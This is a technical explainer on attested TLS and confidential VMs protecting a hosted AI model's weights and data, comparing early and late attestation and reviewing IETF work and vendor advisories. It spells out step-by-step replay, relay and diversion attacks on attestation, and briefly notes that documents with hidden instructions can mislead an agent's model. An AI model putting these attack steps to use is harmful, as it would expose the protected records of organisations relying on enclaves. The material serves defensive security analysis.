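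According to Gregor and colleagues, AMD's and Intel's confidential VMs have a similar problem if they load libraries or data from the host after booting, but the team did not build a version of the repair for them. On SEV-SNP, a hash of the configuration in HOST_DATA can do much of what the repair does, provided that A's measured code rejects any other configuration. Putting a one-time token in the configuration would also make each launch unique.

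### Somebody swaps enclave A's weights

Suppose the organisation has tested and agreed to use version 1 of the company's model. The company sends the weights to A after A launches, and A keeps them on an encrypted disk. A week later, an engineer with the disk key and access to the storage replaces the file with version 2, which the organisation has never tested. The serving program reloads the file while the VM keeps running. B requests a new report, and its measurement, policy and firmware versions are the same as before.

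B can find out whether A's model has changed only if A's measured code keeps track of the weights. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), which deals with providers that quietly substitute a different model, proposes running open-source serving software inside a TEE. The software hashes the weights and ensures that a model name always goes with the same hash. The weights can stay secret. To be stricter, the company could put version 1's hash in A's image, or in the configuration that HOST_DATA covers, and have the software refuse any other weights. Every new version of the model would then require a new launch.

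Hashing a large model takes time, so *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes an enclave that does it once, at startup. For each answer, the enclave signs a statement that covers this hash, the inputs and the system prompt (the fixed instructions the model receives with every request). This is sound if the weights cannot change after startup. If A's server could load a changed file without hashing it, its statements would still contain version 1's hash.

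A program can also hash one file and load another if it checks the file and then opens it again by name, because somebody with access to the storage can replace the file in between. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a system that serves LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify an existing model. The system avoids this problem by loading the model from the same bytes it has just verified. Startup took 8 percent longer than it did when loading by file name, but the 95 percent interval ran from 10 percent shorter to 30 percent longer, so there may be no real difference.

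A hash of the weights, like a hash of code, is useful only if somebody can connect it to something they have examined. Companies often quantise a model, which means storing its numbers less precisely to save memory, and the smaller file has a different hash from the one the organisation tested. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the enclave quantises the model itself and signs both hashes, which links the two files much as an attestable build links source to binary.

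### Asking again

B can request new evidence repeatedly, but if A's report contains only a launch measurement, new reports mainly reveal changes to the machine, such as a REPORT_ID that belongs to a different running VM or firmware that no longer meets B's minimum version. To show software changes after launch, A has to add to its evidence while it runs.

TDX's runtime measurement registers, or a virtual TPM on SEV-SNP, can record changes made after launch, because A's software can extend them but not rewrite them. Suppose A extends a register each time it loads weights. If an engineer switched A to version 2 and then restored version 1 before B's next request, the register would still show that A had loaded version 2.

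Linux can record files in this way through its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). As programs access files, the kernel hashes those that its policy selects, writes each path and hash to a log and extends a register. A verifier checks that replaying the log gives the register's value, then evaluates the entries. Imamura describes policies that allow only listed hashes and others that reject library versions with known flaws. B can learn about a bad file from this kind of record, but the record does not stop A from using the file. PS-UIE argues that existing mechanisms protect the kernel's code but leave programs, interpreters and shared libraries exposed, and it proposes enforcement for these too.

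The record is only as reliable as the software that writes it. An intruder who takes over A's kernel can stop it from adding entries, though the earlier ones remain. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) examines what is needed to trust evidence from an application that has become hostile. The measuring code and its records must be in protected memory that the application cannot change, enter at the wrong point or reach through system calls. On SEV-SNP, privilege levels can separate the measuring code from the application in a similar way.

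*AttestLLM* (2025) repeatedly checks language models that run on users' own devices, outside the TEE. The TEE looks for a watermark in the model's layers and stops the model at the first mismatch.

| What A does | What B learns after the swap |
| --- | --- |
| Reports only the launch measurement | Nothing, however often it asks |
| Refuses weights that don't match a fixed hash | Version 2 never loads |
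| Hashes the weights once at startup | Nothing, if the server can reload without hashing |
| Hashes the file, then opens it again to load it | Possibly the wrong hash, if somebody exchanges the file in between |
| Hashes the same bytes that it loads | Version 2's hash, when A next reports it |
| Also extends a register at every load | Version 2's hash, even if version 1 is back |

The last two methods leave a gap until B's next request. B could close most of it by asking for new evidence before each batch of records, since an SEV-SNP report takes only a few milliseconds.

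### Attacks that change no measured code

An attacker who exploits a memory bug in A's serving program can make it run instructions that are already loaded, in an order its programmers never intended. A loads no new file, so its measurement registers stay the same and B's next check succeeds.

Agents have a similar weakness, because a tool that runs on somebody else's server can change without leaving any trace in A's evidence. Running the tools inside the enclave helps somewhat, but a manifest like the one Thijsman and colleagues use limits only which channels a tool may use, not what it sends through them. Signed statements that cover the inputs and the system prompt, as in the Trusted Model Environment, could help an investigator later identify which document misled the model. They would not warn B beforehand, because a hash does not show whether a document contains hidden instructions.

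A simple precaution against an intruder in A's memory is to relaunch A regularly from its measured image. Each launch gets a new REPORT_ID, so B can refuse an instance that has been running for too long. After a relaunch, the intruder has to break in again, but the bug is still there, and so is anything they saved to A's encrypted disk.

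## How is attestation built into an encrypted connection?

The last of the four checks that each enclave must make on its peer is that the connection ends inside the attested enclave. An attestation report alone cannot establish this, so the protocol that opens the connection must do so.

Most designs add attestation to TLS, a combination known as attested TLS. They differ in when the chip signs the evidence, which can be before the connection opens, while it is opening, or afterwards. Sardar (2026) compares the three options in *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation*. He openly argues for the last and is the first author of the leading proposal for it, but he also collects comments from developers who have built such systems and from people who disagree with him.

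### What TLS 1.3 does

A TLS connection begins with a handshake, a short exchange that gives the two ends shared keys. Enclave B sends the queries, so B is the client and A is the server.

1. B picks a random secret x and sends the public value X = g^x, called its key share. The number g is public, and nobody can feasibly work out x from X.
2. A picks a secret y and sends its own key share, Y = g^y. Both ends can now compute g^xy, which an eavesdropper who sees only X and Y cannot.
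3. A sends its certificate and signs all the messages so far with the certificate's private key. This shows B that the holder of that key chose Y.
4. Each end sends a Finished message, a keyed checksum of the exchange that exposes any tampering.

Both ends derive traffic keys from g^xy and the handshake messages, and use these keys to encrypt everything that follows. A may use the same certificate key for months, but it picks a new y for each connection. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* that a thief with the certificate key can impersonate the server on new connections but cannot decrypt one that the real server has set up.

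TLS also lets an application derive further secret values from a connection, using a function called the exporter:

exporter value = TLS-Exporter(label, context, length)

The label names the purpose, and the context is any extra data that both ends know. Both ends of a connection get the same value, which is unrelated to the value from any other connection. The value does not reveal the traffic keys, so an application can use it safely.

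A certificate normally vouches for a name, such as a web address. Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel* that it gives no assurance about the software or hardware behind the name. The client usually presents no certificate, although the server can ask for one.

### Evidence inside the certificate

The simplest form of attested TLS uses only ordinary certificates. In RA-TLS, which began on Intel's SGX, enclave A obtains an attestation report containing a hash of its public key and puts the report in a self-signed certificate. B opens a normal TLS connection, but instead of checking for a certificate authority's signature, it appraises the report and checks that the hash matches the certificate's key. The handshake signature shows that the other end holds the private key. For mutual attestation,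 A requests a client certificate and B supplies one made in the same way.

Yaroslav Rosomakho co-chairs Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT), the IETF group that works on attested TLS. Commenting as an individual, he says this approach leaves both TLS and the application's protocol unchanged and lets an enclave reuse its evidence. If A had thousands of clients, it could request one report at startup instead of one per connection.

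Sardar objects that without a nonce from B, the chip may have signed a reused report at any time in the past, so B can't use it to determine A's state when the connection opens. Rosomakho replies that a short validity period can be good enough if the checking party has a trustworthy clock. But B may have only its host's clock, which the host could set back.

A second concern is that the private key could leak. Gu and colleagues classify designs by whether the link between the evidence and the key remains usable indefinitely, until a scheduled renewal, or for a single connection. They put RA-TLS in the scheduled renewal group. If A's key leaks, whoever has it can present A's certificate from any machine until the certificate expires.

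### Evidence during the handshake

In early attestation, the chip signs its evidence during the handshake, so the evidence is as fresh as the connection. B sends a challenge in its opening message, A's chip signs a report that covers the challenge, and A returns the report before the handshake ends. *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (Sheffer, 2026) proposes TLS extensions for this approach, which are meant to work with any attestation technology and to let both sides attest in the same handshake.

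With early attestation, TLS carries the evidence, so the developers of A and B do not need to add a message exchange of their own. If the check also runs inside the handshake, B's program cannot send a record before A has passed, because the connection is not yet open. Early attestation also saves a round trip and suits a client that connects, asks one question and disconnects. Rosomakho adds that in streaming and real-time applications, a delay at the start may do less harm than a pause after the session has begun.

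Markus Rudy, who worked on Edgeless Systems' Contrast, reports "massive drawbacks" to its approach of both sending and appraising evidence during the handshake. Appraisal can take orders of magnitude longer than a normal handshake and usually involves calls to remote services, which interferes with timeouts. His team could do it only because Go's TLS library lets a program run its own code during the handshake, which he says is rare. When appraisal fails, TLS returns a brief alert that is too vague to explain why.

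Some products have no dedicated field for the challenge, so they put it in TLS fields meant for other purposes, such as the server name.

Early evidence also exposes the server, because A has to send its report to any stranger who connects.

If A loads a model's weights and records their hash before it accepts connections, a report signed during the handshake can include that record. The handshake cannot cover weights that change later, and B would have to open a new connection to check them. Sardar's further argument that the handshake comes too early to cover changing facts, such as a model's weights, is therefore only partly right.

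### Evidence after the handshake

Exported authenticators, an IETF standard (RFC 9261), let either end of an open TLS connection ask the other to present a certificate and sign with its key. The application carries these messages over the encrypted connection. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) adds attestation evidence to the certificate message in this exchange, without changing TLS itself.

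Each request contains a context, which carries the checking party's nonce. When B asks A for evidence, A computes:

exporter value = TLS-Exporter("Attestation", context, 32)

binder = H(A's public key ‖ exporter value)

H is the hash function used by the connection's chosen encryption method. A's chip signs the binder as part of the report. B gets A's public key from the certificate and can compute the exporter value from its own end of the connection, so it recomputes the binder and compares it with the one in the report.

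The exporter value ties the evidence to this connection. If a host sat between the enclaves with a separate connection to each, the two connections would have different exporter values, so the binder in A's report would not match the one B computes. The public key ties the evidence to the key that signs A's reply. The context shows that A produced the report after B's request.

Sardar and colleagues also require the evidence to contain a separate hash of the public key. On SEV-SNP, both values can go into one field:

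REPORT_DATA = binder ‖ H(A's public key)

With SHA-256, the two halves fill the field exactly. With SHA-384 they would need 96 bytes, so A and B would have to hash the two together or allow only encryption methods that use SHA-256. The draft by Sardar and colleagues is not tied to any particular chip and does not prescribe a layout. The July 2026 version also gives the exporter's label as "Attestation" in one place and "Attestation Binding" in another. Two programs that used different layouts or labels would reject each other's genuine evidence, so the company and the organisation need to agree on such details in advance.

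Leaving TLS unmodified keeps its existing security proofs and certifications valid. Rudy notes that the same design could also run over other secure protocols, such as Noise. Ayoub Benaissa, another participant in the discussion, says his team built a working demonstration within weeks. Sardar says that Google, Microsoft and SCONE all attest after the handshake. In *Standardization and Open-source Implementation of Attested TLS for Confidential Computing*, Sardar and peg describe an unfinished implementation of the exported-authenticator design, with a test on Intel TDX.

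The strongest reason to attest late is that either enclave can request attestation again at any time without closing the connection. B needs this to detect changed weights. If one check is enough, the enclaves can do it immediately after the handshake. Sardar concludes that late attestation covers every identified use of early attestation, but not the reverse.

The case for its security is less complete. Researchers have found relay and diversion attacks on designs that attest during the handshake. In these attacks, a party accepts evidence from the wrong machine. Sardar and colleagues state that formal analysis of their own design is still in progress, so the absence of a published attack on it is weak evidence that it is secure.

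### Both directions, step by step

The exported-authenticator draft defines what the messages contain but leaves their delivery to the application. Reddy and Tschofenig (2026), in *Application-Layer Transport for Exported Authenticators and Attestation*, propose a protocol for delivering them. Enclaves A and B could use the two together as follows:

1. B opens a TLS 1.3 connection to A. So far, B has checked only A's ordinary certificate.
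2. A announces which attestation models and evidence formats it supports, and B selects one of each. If the announcement does not come first, B ends the connection, so nobody can quietly skip attestation.
3. B sends A a request with a new random context.
4. A computes the binder and requests a report from its chip. It replies with its certificate, the report, a signature made with its private key and a Finished message for this exchange.
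5. B checks the signature and the Finished message, then recomputes the binder and compares it with REPORT_DATA. It also appraises the rest of the report.
6. A sends B a request with a context of its own.
7. B replies with its own certificate, signature and report. B's binder uses B's public key and an exporter value computed from A's context.
8. A makes the same checks on B.
9. Once both enclaves have accepted, B sends its first question.

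Neither enclave may send private data before step 9. Sardar and colleagues forbid sending application data to a peer before attestation is complete, and they want both ends to agree that it has succeeded. Reddy and Tschofenig's July 2026 version defines messages for capabilities, requests, replies and errors, but none for success, so B cannot tell from A's silence whether A's checks have passed. Each enclave could send a short notice of acceptance after its own checks, and hold back private data until it has also received the other's notice.

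The two halves can overlap, because either end may send its request while it waits for an answer. This saves time, but each enclave then sends its evidence to a peer it has not yet checked. A can limit this exposure by requiring a client certificate from the organisation during the handshake, so that clients without one never receive its report.

A failed check ends the connection, unless the cause is a temporary failure of the attestation service, in which case the requesting enclave waits and tries again. The error codes distinguish a failed cryptographic check, such as a wrong binder, from valid evidence that breaks the receiver's policy, which addresses part of Rudy's complaint about debugging.

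### What the binder depends on

The binder protects B only if A generated its private key inside the enclave and the key never leaves it. A's TLS software must also run there, as part of the measured code. Large services often end the TLS connection at a gateway that distributes requests among many machines. If the company did this, the gateway would decrypt B's records before A received them, even if a genuine enclave produced the report.

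The separate key hash guards against a similar mistake. TLS software supplies the binder, and in a split design that software may run outside the enclave. If A's enclave signed any binder it received, the outside software could use its own key and obtain genuine evidence for that key. The enclave therefore has to add the hash itself, and only for a key it generated.

Sardar and colleagues also require that only trusted code can request evidence. If A let a plug-in request reports freely, the plug-in could obtain a report attesting to a key held on another machine.

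The exported-authenticator design keeps ordinary certificate checks, unlike RA-TLS with self-signed certificates. The company and the organisation must therefore agree on a certificate authority or accept each other's. The enclave can present evidence to the authority when it applies for a certificate, then use that certificate for many connections. The report is sent alongside the certificate, not inside it, so the enclave can send a new report without waiting for a new certificate, which an authority can take seconds or minutes to issue.

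A TLS client that has connected before can resume its session with a saved ticket, and can even send data in its first message. The TLS software does not track whether the application has finished attesting, so a resumed session could carry records before attestation is complete. Since July 2026, the draft has banned both features on attested connections, so B has to repeat the full handshake and the attestation each time it reconnects.

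If B asks for evidence twice on one connection, both answers can be valid without coming from the same machine. The minutes of the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting* in March 2026 record that Jonathan Hoyland's formal analysis found no link between one exported authenticator and the next. Sardar expected runtime measurements to provide that link. On SEV-SNP, B can also compare the REPORT_ID fields in the two reports.

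Reddy and Tschofenig's design supports repeated attestation only over HTTP, where the attestation messages travel on a separate stream alongside the application's traffic. Their simpler version, which runs directly over TLS, allows attestation only at the start of the connection. Model servers usually use HTTP, so this limit should matter little for A and B.

### How long it takes

One argument for attesting during the handshake is that it saves a round trip, the time it takes to send a message and get an answer. Rudy doubted that the saving matters and timed Contrast in a test lab in January 2026. He called the test a quick experiment, and Sardar describes the results as preliminary.

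| Step | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Connect and send the evidence (median) | 140 ms | 1,020 ms |
| Appraise the evidence | Not measured | 340 ms |

Opening the underlying network connection took 0.5 milliseconds on the same machine and less than 2 milliseconds between neighbouring machines, so one round trip within a data centre is negligible compared with attestation. Rosomakho objects that this depends on distance. A round trip between continents can take 100 milliseconds or more, which is comparable to the SEV-SNP figure but much smaller than the TDX figure. Sardar has asked for measurements over longer distances.

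Better software could probably reduce these times. The chip needs only a few of the 140 milliseconds to produce an SEV-SNP report. Rudy could not explain why TDX was so slow. He attributed its appraisal time to web requests, which a verifier could avoid by storing Intel's files locally. He expected AMD appraisal to take about as long because the verifier has to fetch the VCEK certificate, though the host could store a copy to avoid that.

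Suppose that appraisal also takes 340 milliseconds for mutual attestation on SEV-SNP. Each direction then takes about 480 milliseconds, so attesting in both directions takes roughly a second if the enclaves take turns and half that if they work in parallel. The delay hardly matters if A and B keep one connection open all day. If B opened a new connection for each question, the delay could be about as long as the model takes to produce a short answer.

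### What the IETF has decided

The SEAT group has not chosen between early and late attestation. Under its IETF charter, a solution may add TLS extensions but may not add messages, or remove or change existing ones. It also may not alter the key schedule, the steps by which TLS derives its keys. Evidence must be fresh for each connection, and the solution must not weaken the security or privacy of ordinary TLS.

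The first early-attestation proposal broke these rules, according to the chairs' slides on the IETF site. In March 2026, Sheffer, Fossati and colleagues presented a revised version in *Early Attestation at SEAT, IETF-125*. They had moved the evidence from a new message into an extension of the existing certificate message, and redefined their binder so that it no longer depended on changes to the key schedule. They also offered several ways to attest again later.

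Sheffer asked the group to adopt the draft, and Sardar objected that it still altered the key schedule. Sardar also criticised the three options for repeated attestation, saying that one had problems with its threat model, another required a new connection and the third did not work when the server had to attest. He had earlier published an objection through the IETF, which has since expired, disputing that the first version was compatible with standard TLS.

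Sheffer, Fossati, Reddy and Mihalcea helped write both the early and the late attestation proposal, so they evidently see a use for each. Sardar is the main advocate of late attestation alone.

Participants at the meeting were not ready to choose a solution. When asked whether they had read the latest early-attestation draft, seven said yes and 19 said no. The chairs said the group would first adopt a document describing the use cases, then compare the proposals against it, and only then adopt a solution.

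By 24 October 2026, the group had completed the first of these steps. The IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* page listed the use-cases document as its only adopted draft. Both proposals were updated in September but were still individual drafts, as was Reddy and Tschofenig's transport protocol. Such drafts expire after six months and can change at any time, so a company that builds on one now should expect to revise its software.

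### Services that nobody wants to modify

The exporter is useful only to an application that can call it. Many existing services hide TLS inside a library or web server, and their operators may be unwilling or unable to change this. Rosomakho suggested putting a separate gate between TLS and the application. The gate would attest after the handshake and block all data until the check succeeds.

TLSLatch (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) works much like this, but ties the evidence to the server's key share Y instead of an exporter value. Both key shares cross the network unencrypted, so other software can see them without the application's help. The evidence shows that Y came from inside the confidential VM. Only the holder of the secret y can derive the traffic keys from Y, so the party that decrypts B's records must be the one that created Y in the enclave. A gate on the client's machine holds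 back outgoing traffic until it has verified the evidence. The TLS connection then continues normally, without a second layer of encryption.

Because y changes with every connection, this binding lasts for only one connection, whereas the key in RA-TLS can be reused across connections. TLSLatch still checks the service's ordinary certificate separately. It requires no changes to applications, TLS libraries or certificates, and supports mutual attestation between confidential VMs.

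Gu and colleagues tested TLSLatch with a server on Hygon CSV, a Chinese technology for confidential VMs, and clients on Linux, Windows and macOS. For 1 KB requests, it cut completion time by 56.9 to 65.5 percent compared with an open-source gateway that carries the application's TLS connection inside a second, attested one. For 64 MB requests, it was 43.8 to 82.4 percent faster than the method of Alibaba Cloud's confidential AI service, which encrypts the contents of each request separately. Both comparisons are with other protected channels, so they do not measure how much overhead TLSLatch adds to plain TLS. The times would also differ on AMD's chips.

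A batch mode uses one attestation for several connections and confirms them later. This seems a poor fit for enclave B, because B should not send records before it has accepted A. The standard mode suits B better, particularly if the organisation's database client uses a TLS library that lacks the exporter.

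## How can genuine evidence come from the wrong machine?

An attestation report is a signed string of bytes, and anyone who receives it can pass it on. Enclave B can therefore hold a valid report about enclave A while its connection leads somewhere else. An impostor can cause this by replaying old evidence, relaying fresh evidence from another machine, or diverting the connection to a real enclave in the wrong place. A design that stops one of these attacks may still allow the others.

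In the examples below, B wants to send a record to A, and the impostor controls the network between them. As before, B requires that the chip is genuine, the code is what B expects, the evidence is fresh, and the connection ends inside the enclave that the evidence describes.

### Replay

Suppose A puts its report in its certificate, as in RA-TLS, and B sends no nonce.

1. In March, the impostor connects to A and saves the certificate. All four requirements hold for anyone who connects to A that day.
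2. In April, the impostor exploits a bug in A's server program and copies the private key that matches the certificate. The key no longer shows that a connection ends inside A, so B can no longer confirm the fourth requirement from it.
3. In May, B connects to the impostor, which presents the March certificate and signs the handshake with the stolen key. The chip and the code are right. Freshness fails because the report is two months old, and the fourth requirement fails because the connection ends at the impostor.

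A nonce from B would stop this attack. *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) lists replay and diversion as the known attacks on designs that sign evidence before the handshake.

### Relay

A nonce doesn't help if the impostor can get A to sign it. Suppose A's report covers only the nonce.

1. B opens a connection to the impostor, believing it to be A, and sends a nonce. B has not accepted anything yet, so no requirement has failed.
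2. The impostor opens its own connection to A and sends the same nonce.
3. A's chip signs a report containing the nonce, and A returns it. The first three requirements hold for A.
4. The impostor passes the report to B, whose checks of the chip, code and freshness all succeed. The fourth requirement fails because B's connection ends at the impostor.
5. B sends its record, and the impostor reads it.

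If the report also covers A's public key, B expects a handshake signature from the matching private key, so the impostor needs a copy of that key. It gets a fresh report from A, sends B its own key share and signs the handshake with the stolen key. It can then read B's traffic because it chose the key share. *TLS and TEEs*, by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, describes this attack on Cocos AI, the confidential computing platform they develop. The paper's diagram shows the impostor decrypting the traffic with the stolen key, but in TLS 1.3 that key can only sign.

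### Diversion

In a diversion, the impostor does not need to steal a key or forward a report.

1. The impostor obtains the company's image, which may be public, and starts it on a genuine AMD server of its own. The chip and the code meet the first two requirements.
2. B tries to connect to A, and the impostor redirects the connection to this copy.
3. The copy generates a key and requests a report containing B's nonce. The report is fresh and the connection ends inside the enclave that produced it, so all four requirements hold.
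4. B sends its record to an enclave that the company has never run.

The attack works because the list does not require the enclave to belong to the party B meant to reach. The copy runs the right code, but the impostor hosts it and can watch its side channels, attack the hardware and supply anything the image loads after launch, such as the model weights. The organisation's records may also have left the country where the law requires them to stay. Neither HOST_DATA nor a signed ID block prevents the attack, because the impostor can launch its copy with the same HOST_DATA value and reuse the ID block.

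*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) traces the problem to ambiguous ideas of identity in attested TLS. Some designs rely on the measurement, which identifies only a program, and drop the certificate that would tie the server to a name. At the open-source conference FOSDEM, Sardar and peg (2026) noted that the measurement does not cover the hostname, so an attacker can divert a client to a different data centre. SC Media UK describes the flaw as a focus on software integrity rather than server location.

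### Testing the ways to bind evidence

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet searched for relay attacks on designs that attest during the handshake in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (2026), a paper accepted at ESORICS, a European security conference. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a description of a protocol for ways to violate a stated property. ProVerif normally treats the cryptography as unbreakable and gives the attacker control of the network, so it finds flaws in the protocol's design. They started from a version of attested TLS in which Sardar's earlier team had already fixed the diversion attacks.

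The researchers tested this property:

B accepts evidence e on a connection with secret s, and A issued e on a connection with secret t ⇒ s = t

In a relay, s and t differ, because B shares one secret with the impostor and A shares another. The researchers tested the property for three secrets that TLS produces as the handshake proceeds:

| Binding level | Secret tied to the evidence | What TLS uses it for |
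| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The Diffie-Hellman secret g^xy | Deriving the later keys |
| 2 | The client's handshake traffic key | Encrypting the client's Finished message |
| 3 | The client's application traffic key | Encrypting the records that B sends |

A design that reaches one level also reaches those below it. The team tried seven values that A could place in its report. In the table, the TLS nonce is the random number that every client sends in its opening message, and the attestation nonce is a separate number that B sends for attestation. The early exporter is an exporter value that both ends can compute before the handshake finishes.

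| Value in the report | Designs that use it | Highest level reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, original design | None |
| Attestation nonce | None named | None |
| Early exporter | None named | 1 |
| A's public key | None named | None |
| Attestation nonce, early exporter | None named | 1 |
| Attestation nonce, public key | Contrast, Cocos AI up to version 0.8.2, the Confidential Computing Consortium's code, Meta's updated design | None |
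| Attestation nonce, public key, early exporter | An old version of an IETF draft | 1 |

The levels come from the August 2026 revision of *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), an internet draft that collects the findings. In March 2026, *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) reported to IETF mailing lists that every mechanism failed even level 1. Neither text explains why the result for the early exporter changed. The improvement is surprising because, according to the slides, the early exporter is derived only from the client's opening message, which an impostor can forward unchanged.

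### Why the report must depend on a shared secret

The impostor can see the nonces and public keys that most of these designs put in the report. It can forward B's values to A, and A's chip will sign them. When B recomputes the hash from the same values, the result matches, even though A has never communicated with B directly.

The report can instead cover a value derived from g^xy, the secret that both ends of a connection compute from their key shares. If the impostor forwards the key shares X and Y unchanged, A and B get the same secret and the report matches, but the impostor cannot compute that secret and can only pass along encrypted traffic. If the impostor substitutes its own key share, it can read B's traffic, but its connections to A and B then have different secrets, so the value in A's report doesn't match the one that B computes.

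Sardar and colleagues propose a binder of this kind. It changes the handshake message in which A signs with its certificate key, and it reaches level 2. They believe that designs that attest only during the handshake cannot reach level 3 without further assumptions. The application traffic key depends on every message up to A's Finished message, including the certificate message that carries the evidence, so a report containing a value derived from this key would have to depend on itself.

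An impostor who does not know g^xy cannot read B's records even at level 2, so including a shared secret at all probably matters more in practice than moving from level 2 to level 3. Sardar and colleagues still call level 2 insufficient, because the handshake traffic key encrypts only the client's Finished message, not B's records.

### The precondition: a leaked TLS key

The attack on designs that include A's public key works only if A's private TLS key has leaked, which is why people disagree about how serious the flaw is. Miladinovic and colleagues argue that an attacker must both break the enclave's memory isolation and intercept the connection. Cocos AI creates a new key for every connection, which leaves little time to steal it. An attacker who can read A's memory can probably read B's records there, without impersonating anyone.

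A key can leak even when the rest of the memory does not. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet give the example of a key loaded into the enclave at runtime, which leaves a copy outside. *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link* (Kolga and Albers, 2026) describes a memory bug that lets an attacker read the key from a proxy inside the VM. The attacker can then run a rogue server elsewhere, so a brief break-in has lasting effects. The paper cites a principle from Guttman, Rowe and colleagues that attestation should not depend on secrets that a temporary compromise can reveal.

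An attacker may not need to steal a key that is predictable. Sardar and colleagues point to CVE-2025-62626, a flaw in which some Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while reporting success. Software that relied on those values could generate a weak TLS key. The chip would still sign the hash of the public key in REPORT_DATA, because it does not interpret that field. They do not claim that this flaw broke any attested TLS product.

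The binding levels do not reflect this precondition. Neither a report that covers only a nonce nor one that also covers A's public key reaches any level, although the impostor needs a stolen key only in the second case. Adding the public key is therefore an improvement for a service whose keys are well protected.

### CVE-2026-33697 and the responses

The CVE system gives each publicly disclosed flaw its own number. CVE-2026-33697 covers Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX, according to CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697*. The same weakness affects other products, some with their own advisories and some with none. Most of the dates below come from the draft's September 2026 revision.

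| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 7 October 2025 | Researchers report the flaw to the first vendor |
| 14 December 2025 | The vendor acknowledges it |
| 11 January 2026 | Researchers inform the IETF |
| 27 February | Cocos AI's developers describe the flaw publicly |
| 23–26 March | Cocos AI publishes an advisory, and the CVE appears |
| 9–10 July | Privasys accepts that the CVE applies to two of its libraries |
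| 17–22 July | The Confidential Computing Consortium's code is declared vulnerable, then archived |
| 23 July | The authors of the older early-attestation draft withdraw it |
| 29 July | Edgeless Systems publishes an advisory for Contrast |
| 16 August | Cocos AI publishes two more advisories |
| 3–6 September | Privasys publishes seven advisories and moves two libraries to attestation after the handshake |

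**Cocos AI.** Miladinovic and colleagues accepted the analysis but argued that the memory isolation of current hardware, when properly configured, still protected users. In *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, Oina and Miladinovic describe the repair in version 0.9.0. The repair follows the exported-authenticator design, so the evidence now covers an exporter value. They claim level 2 and call this the state of the art for attestation during the handshake, but their diagram shows attestation after the handshake.

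The August 2026 advisories concern errors in how the verifier checks evidence. On SEV-SNP, it could accept evidence with empty or missing REPORT_DATA, and on TDX, it could associate evidence with the wrong session. Including an exporter value in the report does not help if the verifier never checks it.

Edgeless Systems acknowledged in its July advisory that Contrast's attestation is vulnerable to relay attacks. In September, Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast as vulnerable.

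**Privasys** changed its design the most. On 4 September it archived the early-attestation code in its modified versions of two TLS libraries, one for Rust and one for Go. Two days later it published two advisories about its early-attestation client code, covering a diversion attack and changes between the time of attestation and the time of use.

The affected code was a proof of concept that the Confidential Computing Consortium's attestation group had adopted. Archiving it signals that developers should not build on it, but does not fix the copies they have already made.

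Meta's Private Processing originally tied its evidence only to the client's TLS nonce. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the system in 2025 and did not find the relay attack, and Sardar reports that the reviewers used no formal methods. Between the draft's August and September revisions, Sardar and colleagues moved Meta's updated specification to the group that combines an attestation nonce with the server's public key. They still call it vulnerable, but under this specification an impostor should also need the server's private key. They list no advisory from Meta, so the revised specification is the main sign of the company's position.

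Sardar and colleagues also say that the newer early-attestation proposal to the IETF is still vulnerable to relay attacks, because its binder contains no shared secret. They report that some participants in the IETF group reproduced the attack by putting the proposal's value into the published model. The proposers withdrew only the older draft.

### How much weight the record can bear

Sardar co-wrote the paper on diversion, the paper on relay and the draft that collects the advisories, and he is the lead author of the rival proposal for attesting after the handshake. He is also among the finders of all 14 vulnerability entries in the draft, though some of these describe the same flaw. The first Cocos AI advisory, the CVE and the European Union's copy of the CVE describe one weakness, and five Privasys advisories describe the same missing link to the session in different software packages.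 Another entry, about Contrast's policies failing to detect some substituted images, does not seem from its title to concern the handshake.

Not all the supporting statements are relevant either. Sardar and colleagues write that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security "has attested to it", but the spokesperson they quote did not mention relay attacks. She said only that confidential computing alone cannot meet the requirements of digital sovereignty and does not remove dependencies on services such as identity and key management.

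The vendors' responses are better evidence, because Cocos AI and Privasys both changed their designs despite having commercial reasons to reject the finding. The basic relay is also simple enough to check without ProVerif.

The draft's severity scores do not support its conclusion that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. On the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10, it gives the relay flaw 7.5, Fabricked 5.9 and Staleus 4.0. Different bodies assigned these scores, and Cocos AI itself scored the relay flaw at 7.8. CVSS also scores an attack lower if it requires local access or administrator rights, but an enclave's host already has both.

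One attack can also enable another. A host that uses Fabricked to read A's memory can take the TLS key that the relay attack requires, or simply read B's records. Two physical attacks in the comparison have no CVE or score because the vendors treat such attacks as out of scope.

### Which remedies work

An exporter binder, which is a TLS exporter value included in A's report, stops a relay even if the impostor has A's TLS key, provided that A's enclave rejects values from outsiders and B compares the value with its own. It doesn't stop diversion, because the impostor's copy of A connects directly to B and computes the right value.

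**Attesting after the handshake.** Sardar and colleagues believe that this approach can reach level 3, though they have yet to publish a proof.

Delivering evidence after the handshake is not enough by itself to prevent relays. Kolga and Albers, of Google Cloud and the company Fr0ntierX, use this timing and say that it avoids relays entirely. But their standard token covers only a hash of the server's public key, and they admit that its security depends on the private key staying secret. They recommend exporter values for clients that need a guarantee for each session.

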